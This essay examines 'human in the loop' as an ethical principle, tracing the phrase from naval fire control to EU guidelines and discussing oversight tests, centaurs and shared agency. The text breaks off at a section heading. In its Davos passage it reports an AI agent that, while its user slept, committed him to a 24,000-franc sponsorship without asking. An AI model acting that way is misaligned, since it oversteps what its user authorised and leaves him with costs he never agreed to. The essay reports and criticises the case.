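# Human-in-the-loop as an ethical principle: people as active collaborators with AI

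## The phrase, its history and the principle it now names

"Human in the loop" describes an automated system in which a person takes part in each decision or cycle of operation. Examples include a doctor who reviews every scan that a program marks as suspicious and a clerk who releases, one by one, the payments that a program proposes. Engineers coined the phrase in the mid-twentieth century for people who steered weapons and aircraft. It now also names the ethical principle that people who work with artificial intelligence (AI) should take an active part in its decisions and not merely watch over them.

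"Human in the loop" has three related phrases. A human on the loop monitors a system that runs by itself, and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, the system runs without anyone taking part. "Human in command", the newest, refers to authority over the whole undertaking, including whether to use the system at all. The terms did not develop as a single scale of involvement, although they resemble one, and some of the old confusion about them remains in the ethical principle.

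### From fire control to ethics guidelines

In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) looked for the origin of the phrase after hearing developers and industrial partners use the loop terms more or less at random. They searched the Internet Archive and Google Scholar by hand, and the earliest clear printed use they found was in a note on target tracking in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory progress report. They suspect engineers were already saying it in the 1940s, since a 1948 control textbook uses the similar expression "components in the loop".

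The loop in "human-in-the-loop" was originally a control loop. A fire-control system repeatedly measures the gap between where a weapon points and where the target is, and moves the weapon to close it. A person who works the controls is part of that loop.

Birmingham, who worked for the laboratory, and his co-author Taylor had set out the engineering view of that link in 1954. They were troubled that people adapt. Engineers describe each part of a control loop by its transfer function, the mathematical rule that relates the part's input to its output. Unlike motors, people change their transfer functions to suit the equipment, and will make up for a bad design without anyone noticing. Birmingham and Taylor called this a boon to the designer, but it was also a nuisance, because an equation that fits an operator on one machine will fail on the next. They advised making the operator's task as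 simple as possible mathematically and, where practicable, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier".

An amplifier multiplies its input by a constant, and the operator's ideal job is to do the same. If *e* is the error he sees on his display and *u* is the movement of his hand, then *u* = *Ke*, with *K* fixed, so doubling the error doubles the movement. The job is harder if he must also estimate how fast the error is growing or keep a running total of past errors.

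Birmingham wanted mechanical parts to replace people wherever feasible. But if safety required a person to be present as a monitor, he thought the designer should also give that person the work of any component the person could outperform. Both roles, working part and monitor, were therefore present from the start, although Birmingham and Taylor used "in the loop" only for the working part. By the end of the 1960s, their kind of study had reached the textbooks. *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969) is a NASA-sponsored introduction to the design of manual controls, written for a volume on psychological factors in systems.

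After that the phrase took on several meanings. Anderson and Fort found a 1963 text in which the human in the loop monitors a computer system, and a 1979 text in which the human chooses settings for a program that turned graphs and tables into equations, because the program could not yet choose them efficiently itself. In a 1985 study of interface design, the human is an operator hidden behind an apparently automatic system. By 1988 the phrase covered simulations with live participants. In 1993 it appeared in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs derive their rules from examples, where it meant a person who trains an algorithm. Another writer that year used it to mean any involvement at all.

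The meanings of related terms have been no more stable. "On the loop" first appears, as far as Anderson and Fort could find, in a 2000 paper about touch-feedback devices that let people feel virtual museum objects, and the "on" seems to come from the surface of the object. A decade later it meant watching software plan drone missions, and soon afterwards it also meant guiding such software. "Man out of the loop" was already a catch phrase in 1963, according to Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme. Later writers have disagreed about whether a person who is out of the loop may still watch or come back in.

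The definitions that policy writers now cite date from April 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers to the European Commission, published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). An earlier draft had drawn more than 500 comments. Under the heading *Human Agency and Oversight*, the group defined human in the loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system. It defined human on the loop as the capability to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor the system in operation. Human in command, in the wording that Anderson and Fort quote, is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it.

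The first of these definitions requires only that a person be able to intervene, so a clerk who could stop any payment but has never stopped one would satisfy it. The group also wrote that intervention in every cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. The document that did most to bring the phrase into ethics therefore supports something much weaker than the principle the phrase now names. The EU's later AI Act also uses the term "oversight", and makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

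### Component or overseer

Anderson and Fort think "human-in-the-loop" and its related terms are unfit for ethical work because they rest on two opposed pictures of the human being. In one, the person is an overseer who stands outside the system and answers for it. In the other, the person is a component, which good engineering removes whenever a machine can do the job. "If we succeed in removing ourselves," they ask, "then why do we need an ethics?" They argue that anyone who uses these terms for ethics is trying to build up a human relation to technology with words that measure how far engineers have got in ending it.

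Anderson and Fort draw on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who observed that a hammer looks like a finished, neutral tool only because we forget the tree, the ore, the smelter and the factory behind it. They argue that something similar happens when engineers treat a person as a component. The person's history and purposes are forgotten, leaving only a function that a machine may soon perform. Making the person an overseer does not solve this, they argue, because an overseer too is only there until the machine improves. The overseer's main power, switching the system off, may also be unusable in practice, because nobody can respond to every problem by shutting down an AI system that is built deep into a production line.

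The charge is logically too strong, because one can consistently want a machine to do the arithmetic and a person to do the judging, so long as these are different tasks. The meaning of a phrase can also change, so what naval engineers meant in the 1950s does not settle what a hospital means today. The charge is more convincing as a complaint that "human in the loop" doesn't specify whether the human is deciding anything or only doing a task that nobody has automated yet.

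Recent usage supports Anderson and Fort here. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the terms to levels of risk: a human in the loop for high and medium risk, a human on the loop for low risk, and a human in command where people must keep ultimate authority. But its examples of a human in the loop and a human in command are hard to tell apart. The human in the loop is a researcher who reviews an AI system's selection of participants for a clinical trial, and the human in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial.

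Anderson and Fort would drop the terms and ask instead how far people share in making the technology, and they offer a scale for rating this. Most writers have kept the phrase and tried to give it a better meaning. They could draw on a second line of thought to do so, almost as old as the naval one.

### The partnership tradition

While control engineers tried to reduce the demands on operators, a few computing researchers wondered how much a person could do with a machine's help. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) described the fig tree and the only insect species that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, so neither species can survive without the other. He hoped brains and computers would be coupled as closely, with a person thinking with a computer as they would with a colleague whose competence supplements their own.

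Licklider, an American psychologist, had kept a log of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of what he counted as thinking time went on finding information, plotting graphs, converting figures and otherwise getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting six sets of speech measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and step in when something improbable happened for which the program had no routine. The computer would do the clerical work between decisions. Licklider also expected it to do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in a clearly secondary role. That expectation has dated, since much decision software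 now does pattern-matching.

Licklider also described the arrangement he did not want. In some large control systems of his day, the operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines", and remarked that the people in them were "there more to help than to be helped". He also called them semi-automatic, because their builders had aimed at full automation and fallen short. Licklider was enthusiastic about computers, yet he made half of Anderson and Fort's complaint some sixty years before they did.

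Licklider did not think this partnership would last forever, and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. His case for working together depended on what people and machines were each good at, and could lapse when that changed.

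In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, Engelbart (1962) described the partnership more concretely. He defined augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. In his opening illustration, an architect sits at a screen three feet across and designs a building for a steep hillside with the help of a computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation, enters the walls and floors, moves the whole structure five feet, and asks for the view from the road. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

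Engelbart insisted on improving the whole system of a trained person together with their tools, language and methods. On that view, a better program may improve nothing if its user is untrained or has no suitable way of working. He also imagined an architect storing the finished design and the structure of thought behind it, so that a builder or the client could go through it later and attach notes.

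That client is the closest either man's main example comes to the person today's debate is about. Licklider, working on his graphs, and Engelbart's architect both begin the work themselves, and the machine responds. When an official decides on benefits, the software has often produced its result before she opens the file. That result concerns a third party, the decision subject, who never uses the machine. Licklider and Engelbart argued that partnership with computers would improve thinking. The claim that it also leads to better treatment of the decision subject needs separate arguments, which neither man had reason to make.

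### Joining human and machine intelligence

*Constructing Ethical AI Based on the “Human-in-the-Loop” System* (2023), by philosophers at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, returns to the idea of symbiosis and recommends the human-in-the-loop system as a way to build AI that makes ethical choices. It credits Robert Monarch, a machine-learning expert who wrote a book on the subject, with first proposing such a system. But Monarch cannot have been first, because the Naval Research Laboratory used the phrase in print in 1958, and even the machine-learning sense, a person who trains an algorithm, goes back at least to 1993. He may still deserve credit for the particular method that the philosophers take from his book.

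The method is a way of labelling data, which means marking each example a program learns from with the right answer. The philosophers criticise both of the usual ways of doing this. Human labelling is transparent but slow and expensive, and it carries the labellers' own outlook into the system. It can also be cruel. To build a filter for ChatGPT, OpenAI outsourced the labelling of toxic text to a firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers had to read large amounts of it. Machine labelling is quick and cheap, but opaque and erratic. When the philosophers tested Ask Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that makes moral judgements, it rejected killing one person to save "100,000" but accepted it when the number was written as "a hundred thousand".

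Their remedy is to combine the two. Researchers first survey the public about an ethical scenario. People label a small sample of the answers, and the program labels the rest. Rewards and penalties then adjust the program. It next selects the cases with the least certain labels, along with a varied set of others, for people to label. The cycle repeats until the people agree with the program and with one another.

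The philosophers offer two kinds of support. The first is that a few human labels can greatly reduce errors. One technique cut the error rate on a standard set of images from 38 to 11 per cent with only 250 labels. The second is that systems with people in the loop can beat those without. In a study of pancreatic cancer diagnosis, the model built without human involvement was 15 per cent less accurate. These are respectable results about recognising images, but they are very limited evidence about ethics, where people often dispute what the right label would be and may never all agree. The philosophers accept that without a shared ethical framework such a system can only work locally.

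The human in this loop is also usually a different person from the one in the ethical principle. A labeller works before any patient or claimant has appeared, and is not there when the system is applied to one. The philosophers do want feedback from users after release, and they quote with approval an MIT computer scientist, Solar-Lezama, who thinks a language model should make no important decision on its own. Meeting that demand requires a person at the point of decision, however good the labels are.

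### The ethical principle

In its strongest form, the principle is that whenever an AI system helps to decide something that matters in a person's life, another person should form their own judgement of the case, with enough information and authority for that judgement to change the outcome. This requirement applies however fast or accurate the system becomes.

The last clause, which Licklider would have refused, makes this an ethical principle rather than engineering advice. The clause's plainest defence is in Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, an article based on conversations with two researchers at the Canadian university. The article rejects the idea that human involvement is a feature for developers to add early and remove once a system has proved itself. Benjamin Kwan, a neuroradiologist who studies the use of language models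 in assessing medical trainees, welcomes AI as another voice in such assessments ("a voice, not a verdict", in the article's words) but would never replace the human.

Supporters defend the principle with three claims, the first of which is about accountability. Suppose an AI-assisted recommendation holds back a trainee who deserved to pass. The algorithm cannot answer for the mistake, the institution can blame the procedure, and the examiner can blame the algorithm. But an examiner who has actually judged the case can give reasons for the decision and take responsibility for them.

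The fairness argument for human involvement is that a person can catch what the system gets wrong about an individual or a group. Ali Etemad, an engineer at Queen's, reports that when his group trained the same model on the same data with different training algorithms, some results were more biased than others. Bias can enter, then, through choices that users never see. Removing it also involves choices, since one way to make a system treat groups equally is to make it perform worse for the group it had served best. Etemad does not want that kind of equality, and choosing which kind to pursue requires a value judgement.

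The transparency claim starts from the fact that one can ask a person to explain a decision. A score or ranking tends to look like the outcome of a rule, and people are slower to dispute it. The claim also holds that someone who has to reach a judgement needs to see what the system relied on, so giving people a serious role puts pressure on developers to make that visible.

The claim about fairness is largely a prediction that experiments can test, while the claim about accountability is partly moral, because it depends on what we owe to people whose lives a decision changes.

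Support for the principle extends well beyond one university, though it is often more guarded. Kandikatla and Radeljić connect human involvement with the same three values and add that people need enough independence to challenge what the system produces. They also warn that simply adding a person to the process does not settle who is accountable. In *Human Control over Automation*, a study of EU policy on automated legal decisions, Koulu (2020) observed that people often take the growing demand for ethical AI to require human control over automation. Koulu treated this as an assumption to examine, which is the right approach to all three claims.

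### A caseworker and a score

In a hypothetical example, a caseworker in a benefits office handles 200 claims in each seven-and-a-half-hour working day, which leaves her two and a quarter minutes per claim. A program uses past claims to estimate how likely each new one is to be fraudulent. If this fraud-risk score is above a certain level, the program recommends that the office withhold payment and investigate. One claimant has left a violent partner and moved three times in a year, from shelter to shelter. The score rises with every change of address, and hers is high.

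The office could organise the work in three ways.

1. The score decides alone. The program stops the claimant's payment, and the caseworker never sees the file.
2. The caseworker confirms. Her screen shows the score, the recommendation to hold payment and a button to accept it. She can refuse, but nothing on the screen tells her why the score is high.
3. The caseworker judges first. She reads the file, finds the letter from the shelter and decides to pay. Only then does the score appear, together with its grounds, and she sees that the changes of address produced it. She pays, and reports the fault to a team that has to act on it, so that the next claimant who has fled a violent home does not get a high score for the same reason.

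The first arrangement leaves the human out of the loop. The other two put a human in the loop as the EU's expert group defined it, since the caseworker can intervene in every decision. Only the third makes her an active collaborator, meaning that her own judgement shapes the decision and she can change how the office uses the system. In the second she is a passive supervisor, who contributes only when she overrides the program's recommendation. If in practice she never does, her involvement is nominal and has no effect on what happens to the claimant.

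The third arrangement is also the slowest, because reading a file takes longer than pressing a button. Two and a quarter minutes may not be enough, so an office that wants the third arrangement but keeps the quota at 200 may well end up with the second.

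## What separates a collaborator from a supervisor

The caseworker who confirms the program's recommendation and the one who judges the case first may have the same job title, salary and formal power to refuse. An inspector who read only the office's rules might not be able to tell them apart. Six tests would show the difference, and they apply to any job in which someone works with an automated system.

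1. **Order:** does she form a view of the case before she sees the system's output?
2. **Sight:** can she see the evidence about the case and the grounds for the output?
3. **Time:** does she have long enough to consider the case?
4. **Authority:** can she depart from the output without asking permission or suffering for it?
5. **Correction:** when she finds a fault, does someone change the system or the way the office uses it?
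6. **Difference:** would some decisions come out differently without her judgement?

Difference and correction follow directly from the definition of an active collaborator. She needs order, sight, time and authority for her judgement to have any effect. Order also partly protects her against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

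Difference is the hardest of the six to measure, because how often a caseworker overrides the program doesn't show how carefully she reads the files. Suppose the program recommends holding 20 payments in a day, and two caseworkers each accept 19, an override rate of 5 per cent. One has read every file and found a mistake, while the other has read nothing and pressed the wrong button once. A low rate is also weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful reader has little reason to override a program that is rarely wrong. A better check is to slip in some old files where the office already knows the recommendation was wrong, and count how many the caseworker catches.

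### Supervision done well

Supervisors can also be active. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of an interdisciplinary seminar, defines human oversight as the deliberate work of one or more people who monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. A good supervisor needs to see what the system is doing and to have time and authority, as much as a collaborator does. But she may never form a view of most cases, and most decisions will go ahead without her.

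*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes the same difference in terms of causes. A person in the loop must act before the system can produce any decision. With an overseer, the system produces decisions by default, and she can intervene in any of them without taking part in all of them. On this account, oversight is work for a human on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI system, takes the same view. It compares a person who must approve every output to a gate, and if she routinely lets everything through, she provides no oversight.

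The caseworker who confirms is a gate of this kind. Nothing happens to a claim until she presses the button, so in one sense every outcome depends on her. But the outcomes would be the same whatever she thought of the claimants. The difference test therefore has to be about whether her judgement, rather than just her presence, affects the outcome.

### Who is helping whom

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) divide systems by who controls the decision. In one kind, the system decides and people help it by labelling data, giving advice or correcting its mistakes. In the other, a person decides with the system's help. The paper calls only the first kind "human-in-the-loop" and the second "AI-in-the-loop", so in its terms the ethical principle is named after the opposite of the collaboration it calls for.

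Their example of the first kind is a program that recommends videos. People can tell it that a video is inappropriate, and it takes their feedback into account, but it still chooses what to show. For the second kind, they imagine a doctor who prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury. The software suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may answer that relieving the patient's acute pain matters more, or she may change the prescription if she didn't know about the diabetes. She treated patients before the software arrived and could go on without it.

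How to evaluate a system depends on whether the system or a person makes the decision. If the system decides, its accuracy is a reasonable measure, and its designers have to worry about whether the people advising it are biased or malicious. If a person decides, she has to be able to understand the system's output, and the right measure is the result of the whole practice, such as patients' health. A fraud-risk score could be very accurate on past claims while the office kept withholding money from people entitled to it because of how caseworkers used the score.

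Natarajan and colleagues also sort tasks from several industries into those that suit automation and those that suit collaboration. They put fraud detection under automation, noting that the AI flags suspicious activity and humans confirm it, as the caseworker does. But they add that the two kinds of task are usually nested. Identifying dangerous drug combinations is a well-defined task that suits automation, but it is part of general medical diagnosis, which is less well defined and suits collaboration. Similarly, spotting unusual patterns in claims is a narrow part of deciding whether to pay a woman who has fled a violent partner. An office can automate the first without automating the second, but an arrangement in which the caseworker confirms what the AI flags treats them as a single task.

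However, control is a hard criterion to apply. The caseworker who confirms formally has the final say, so a manager could plausibly call her arrangement AI-in-the-loop. A similar doubt applies to one of the collaborative examples, in which a doctor selects and adapts a treatment plan from a set of AI-generated candidates. She has authority, but she fails the order test if she has not thought about treatment before seeing the list, and a plan missing from it may never occur to her.

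*Humanwashing* (2026) discusses a similar division between automation and collaboration, relates it to older scales of automation, and urges designers to consider a richer range of combinations. It also raises the question of whether a system needs a person's instruction before it acts. This could matter a great deal in a benefits office when caseworkers are too busy to review every decision. A system that stops payments unless a caseworker objects would then hurt claimants, while one that needs her agreement to stop them would cost the office money.

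### Taking part in making the technology

Anderson and Fort rate people by their part in the community that makes a technology. Their scale has three categories, each scored from 1 to 3.

| Category | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Anyone could replace the person | The makers see the person as experienced in several activities | The makers develop the technology around the person's own skills and life |
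| Guidance | The makers merely register what the person does | The makers carry out the person's suggestions | The person designs complex parts of the system with others |
| Persistence | The person contributes to one phase | The person contributes until the project reaches its goals | The contribution carries on into other projects |

A rating consists of three digits in that order, so 111 is the lowest and 333 the highest. Online data labellers score between 111 and 113. Their first two digits are 1 because anyone could do their work and they only supply data, but the last digit rises if later projects reuse the data. The developers of such a project can score 333. End users might score 122 if the developers seek substantial feedback from them and act on it for the lifetime of at least one version.

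For self-driving cars, Anderson and Fort rate the people who develop the algorithms between 222 and 233, depending on what they contribute and for how long. The safety driver, who watches the road and can press a red button to stop the car, scores only 112 or 113. A remote assistant, who advises the car in difficult situations and whose suggestions the car carries out directly, scores 222 or 223. The safety driver would count as a human in command under the EU expert group's definition, because he can shut the system down. Anderson and Fort reply that he is not "really" in command, as he would be if he had helped develop the algorithm.

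Anderson and Fort are right that the power to stop a machine is different from the power to shape it, and the scale helps show this. But it measures a person's relation to the makers, not to the decision. A developer rated 333 may never meet a claimant. A labeller can earn a 3 for persistence because her data stays in use after her job ends, although this gives her no more say. The caseworker who judges first would get a 2 for guidance, since a team has to act on her reports, but nothing for reading the file and paying the claimant. The scale is best understood as a finer version of the correction test. Anderson and Fort care more about the reflection that goes into a rating than about the exact number.

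### Tools that leave room for expertise

Autor, an MIT economist, and Manyika, a Google executive, look for the difference in the tools people use. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) distinguishes automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chain saws. Automation tools replace the user's expertise, while collaboration tools are useful only to someone who has some. They argue that AI can serve either purpose, but not both at once in the same task. An automation tool that fails at its task will also be a bad collaborator, because it gets in the expert's way.

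Autopilots and heads-up displays illustrate the difference. In 2009 ice formed on the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disengaged, and a startled crew with little recent practice in flying by hand lost control of a working aeroplane. A heads-up display shows flight data on a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot is flying the whole time, so there is no sudden handover if the display fails. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing systems.

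Autor and Manyika's main example is CheXpert, an AI system that reads chest X-rays. It had no access to the medical histories and conversations that radiologists also rely on. Two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can find out why, and may arrive at a third that neither had considered, but a radiologist who disagreed with CheXpert could only choose between its estimate and her own. They prefer the design of AMIE, a research prototype from Manyika's own company, which asks follow-up questions, explains its reasoning and shows where it is uncertain. In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) set a more ambitious goal of reciprocity between people and machines, which would test the machine as well as the person.

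Autor and Manyika write that radiologists' accuracy declined when they used CheXpert, but the experiment behind the example found no decline on average. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the image with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. They measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced specialists. The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet its estimates made no difference on average, because diagnoses got better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain.

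Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came partly from the same X-ray. If the same faint shadow has misled both the radiologist and the software, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. A radiologist who treats the software's estimate as separate evidence will be too confident in her conclusion.

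The result for clinical history supports Autor and Manyika because it shows that people can have useful information that the machine lacks. But the experiment did not include a tool that could discuss a case, so it cannot show that such a tool would have helped. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend sending most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes.

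Ge Wang, who designs musical instruments and software at Stanford, made a case for collaborative tools six years before Autor and Manyika. In Stanford HAI's *Humans in the Loop* (2019), he objects to AI that works like a "Big Red Button", delivering an answer but hiding how it got there. To improve the answer, the user has to start again with a different input or rebuild the system. One of his students proposed a program that rewrites legal documents in plainer language, with a slider for the amount of jargon. Another student, Nick Bryan, built a program that separates the instruments in a recording. The user draws rough marks on a picture of the sound to show where an instrument is prominent, listens to the result and marks it again. According to Wang, it did better than fully automatic systems. Both designs let the user steer the work as it happens, whereas CheXpert's users received a finished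 estimate.

A hybrid system can do worse than a fully automatic one if the person doesn't know when to defer to the machine. Wang thinks it can't, since the person can always defer. But in the radiology experiment, 78 per cent of the participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI, and giving them its estimates did not raise their average performance.

### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

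The same tool can also be part of a good job or a terrible one. *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (Doctorow, 2025) describes the difference with two terms from automation theory. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like a human head on a tireless body. A reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine.

Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and critic of technology companies, gives himself as an example of a centaur. He had heard something clever on a podcast but couldn't remember where, so he ran a transcription program over the last 30 hours of audio he had listened to, searched the text, found the passage and played it back to check. His example of a reverse centaur is a freelance writer whose name appeared on a summer reading list, published by Hearst, that recommended books that did not exist. The freelancer had produced nearly all of a 64-page supplement. When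 the journalist Jason Koebler worked on similar lists, he was one of three interns, supervised by an experienced journalist and supported by a fact-checking department. Doctorow doesn't know whether anyone told the freelancer to use AI, but thinks the freelancer could not have done so much work without it.

Radiology offers a cleaner comparison because the software is the same in both cases. In *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, Doctorow imagines a hospital whose radiologists read X-rays as before and look again whenever the software disagrees, even if they then finish 98 a day instead of 100. Doctorow, a cancer patient, would be delighted with that. But he expects the sales pitch to hospitals to be that they can dismiss nine tenths of their radiologists and have the rest sign off the software's diagnoses at great speed and take the blame for its errors.

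This is a necessary correction to Autor and Manyika. The design of a tool can make collaboration possible, but employers decide how many people will use it and how fast they must work. Even if an office bought software that explained every score and prompted the caseworker to challenge it, a quota of 200 claims a day would leave her no time to do so.

By Doctorow's own criterion, centaurs choose when and how to use a machine, while reverse centaurs have it imposed on them. That choice is much of what makes a job bearable, but it isn't quite the same as collaboration. The caseworker who judges first never chose to have a fraud-risk score, yet her judgement still decides the claim. Someone else might freely choose to let a machine do all her thinking. Doctorow grants that centaurs can make poor choices, and he counts anyone who drives a car as a centaur, so the term depends more on whom the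 arrangement serves than on whose judgement decides a case.

### Applying the tests

A writer who accepts nearly everything a chatbot drafts is harder to classify than either caseworker. Suppose she tells the chatbot what she intends to argue in an article about damp in rented flats, reads the draft, changes four words and publishes it.

| Test | Caseworker who confirms | Caseworker who judges first | Writer with a chatbot |
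|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Fails | Passes | Passes for the argument, fails for the wording |
| Sight | Fails: she gets a score without grounds | Passes | Partly: she sees every word, but not where each claim comes from |
| Time | Enough to press a button | Passes only if the quota allows | As much as she likes |
| Authority | On paper | Passes | Complete |
| Correction | Fails | Passes | She can change the next draft, but not the chatbot |
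| Difference | Little or none | Passes | Large before the draft, perhaps small after it |

The caseworker who confirms the AI's recommendations has the power to refuse them, but it is of little use because nothing on her screen gives her a reason to refuse. The caseworker who judges each case before seeing the AI's recommendation does well on every criterion except time, which depends on her employer.

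The difference test gives two results for the writer. Without her there would be no article, or one with a different argument, but her reading of the finished draft changes only four words. Like a low override rate, that small number doesn't show whether she judged the work, because the draft may have been good. Her acceptance is a judgement if she knows the subject and reads carefully enough to notice, for example, an invented tenancy law in the third paragraph. If she would have missed it, she contributed very little beyond the idea for the article. She might also be a reliable judge of the argument but a poor judge of the facts.

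Doctorow would presumably call her a centaur, since she chose the tool and can stop using it. Natarajan and colleagues would probably put her on the automation side. They describe today's large language models as systems in which AI is the main actor and users monitor the results, rating the text with a thumbs up or down. Both descriptions fit her, because Doctorow's is about her freedom and Natarajan's is about the division of labour.

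Collaboration comes in degrees on several scales, but adding up the passes would be a mistake because one failure can cancel other successes. A caseworker with complete authority can do little with ten seconds per file, and even with ample time she needs to see the evidence. An employer who wants collaborators has to find out which test a job fails, since a lower quota will not fix an uninformative screen. How much a failure matters depends on whom it harms. The writer's carelessness may misinform her readers and hurt her own reputation, while the caseworker's leaves a woman in a shelter without money, and that woman had no say in how the office made the decision.

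## Whether a machine can be a collaborator

The ethical principle describes the caseworker as an active collaborator. Because people usually collaborate with someone, this seems to make the fraud-risk score her partner. Many companies and researchers now call AI systems "teammates" and "co-workers". Whether a machine can be a partner depends on what working together involves, which philosophers began to analyse in detail well before such software existed.

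### What it takes to act together

The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered around a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagined the same people making the same movements as dancers in a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, though an onlooker might see no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that much of the debate since has been about what the dancers intend and how their intentions have to fit together.

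Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, gave an influential answer in 1992 with his account of shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features:

1. Mutual responsiveness: each person adjusts their actions and intentions to the other's.
2. Commitment to the joint activity: each intends that they do it together.
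3. Commitment to mutual support: each is prepared to help the other. Bratman weakened this one, so that a willingness to help in some relevant circumstance is enough.

People's more detailed plans also have to be compatible. Two people who each intend to paint a house together don't share an intention if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple.

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) rebuilt the idea from five conditions, using the example of two people travelling to Boston. Each intends that they both go. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of a car. Each intends that their plans mesh and that they respond to each other along the way. Other things being equal, each will keep to the intention if and only if the other does. Finally, all of this is largely out in the open.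 Each therefore has a reason to help with the other's luggage, because each intends the other's journey as well as their own.

Bratman claims that these conditions are sufficient for acting together, but not that they are necessary, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms could also make it possible. A machine that didn't meet them might therefore still be a collaborator of some other kind. He also denies that people who act together must have obligations to each other, since devotees of Ayn Rand who insisted they had none could still play in a string quartet.

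Margaret Gilbert, Bratman's long-standing opponent in this debate, thinks that acting together begins when people openly express their readiness for a joint commitment, and that nobody may then withdraw without the others' agreement. On this kind of view, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, each partner is entitled to rebuke the other for not playing their role properly. A rebuke assumes that the other party owed something better, so a user who swears at a chatbot is not necessarily rebuking it. Gilbert's account would therefore be much harder for a machine to satisfy than Bratman's.

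### An agent goes to Davos

The fraud-risk score fails even Bratman's test. It is the same whatever the caseworker is trying to do, and it has no plan that could mesh with hers. An AI agent is a more serious candidate because it uses tools and takes many steps of its own to pursue a goal, without a person approving each one.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on legal liability, discusses a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to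 attend.

The agent was responsive in one sense, since it must have adjusted to the replies it got in order to negotiate. But mutual responsiveness also means adjusting to what the partner intends. A human assistant would probably have guessed that a man hoping for a few meetings might not have $31,000 to spare, and would have waited for him to wake up. Better design could fix much of this. For example, a developer could build an agent that asks its user before committing them to a payment.

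An agent exists to help its user, and users help agents by supplying a password or clarifying an ambiguous instruction, so mutual support is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Users do this to get the job done, but Bratman's traveller helps with the luggage for the same reason.

The main difficulty is commitment to the joint activity. A stored goal functions partly like an intention, because the agent has to work out how to reach Davos and rule out steps that lead elsewhere. But the goal was to get Heyneman to Davos. Nothing in the story suggests that the agent also aimed for the two of them to achieve this together, or that it would have treated his part in the plan as something to protect. Yao states flatly that current AI systems don't form such "we-intentions", but doesn't test the claim, and it's not obvious what test would settle it. Behaviour alone can't settle it if a system can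 act as though it had the intention without having it.

Yao calls the result a "functional illusion" of shared activity. The system adjusts to feedback, divides the user's goal into steps and keeps track of the conversation, and the user responds by trusting it more and checking it less. In one of Searle's examples, someone who believes he is helping to push a stalled car may sincerely think "we are pushing the car" when the other person is only stretching his calves before a run. Similarly, a user's feeling of working with a partner is poor evidence that there is one.

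Research on conversation supports the same conclusion. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) measured morality, politeness and alignment turn by turn in nearly 27,000 conversations, and concluded that an AI can reproduce the signals of cooperation while the human does the cooperative work. The study covered only conversation, and agents that carry out tasks might do better or worse. Still, it suggests that a friendly and attentive manner is weak evidence that a system is a collaborator.

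### What a team player has to do

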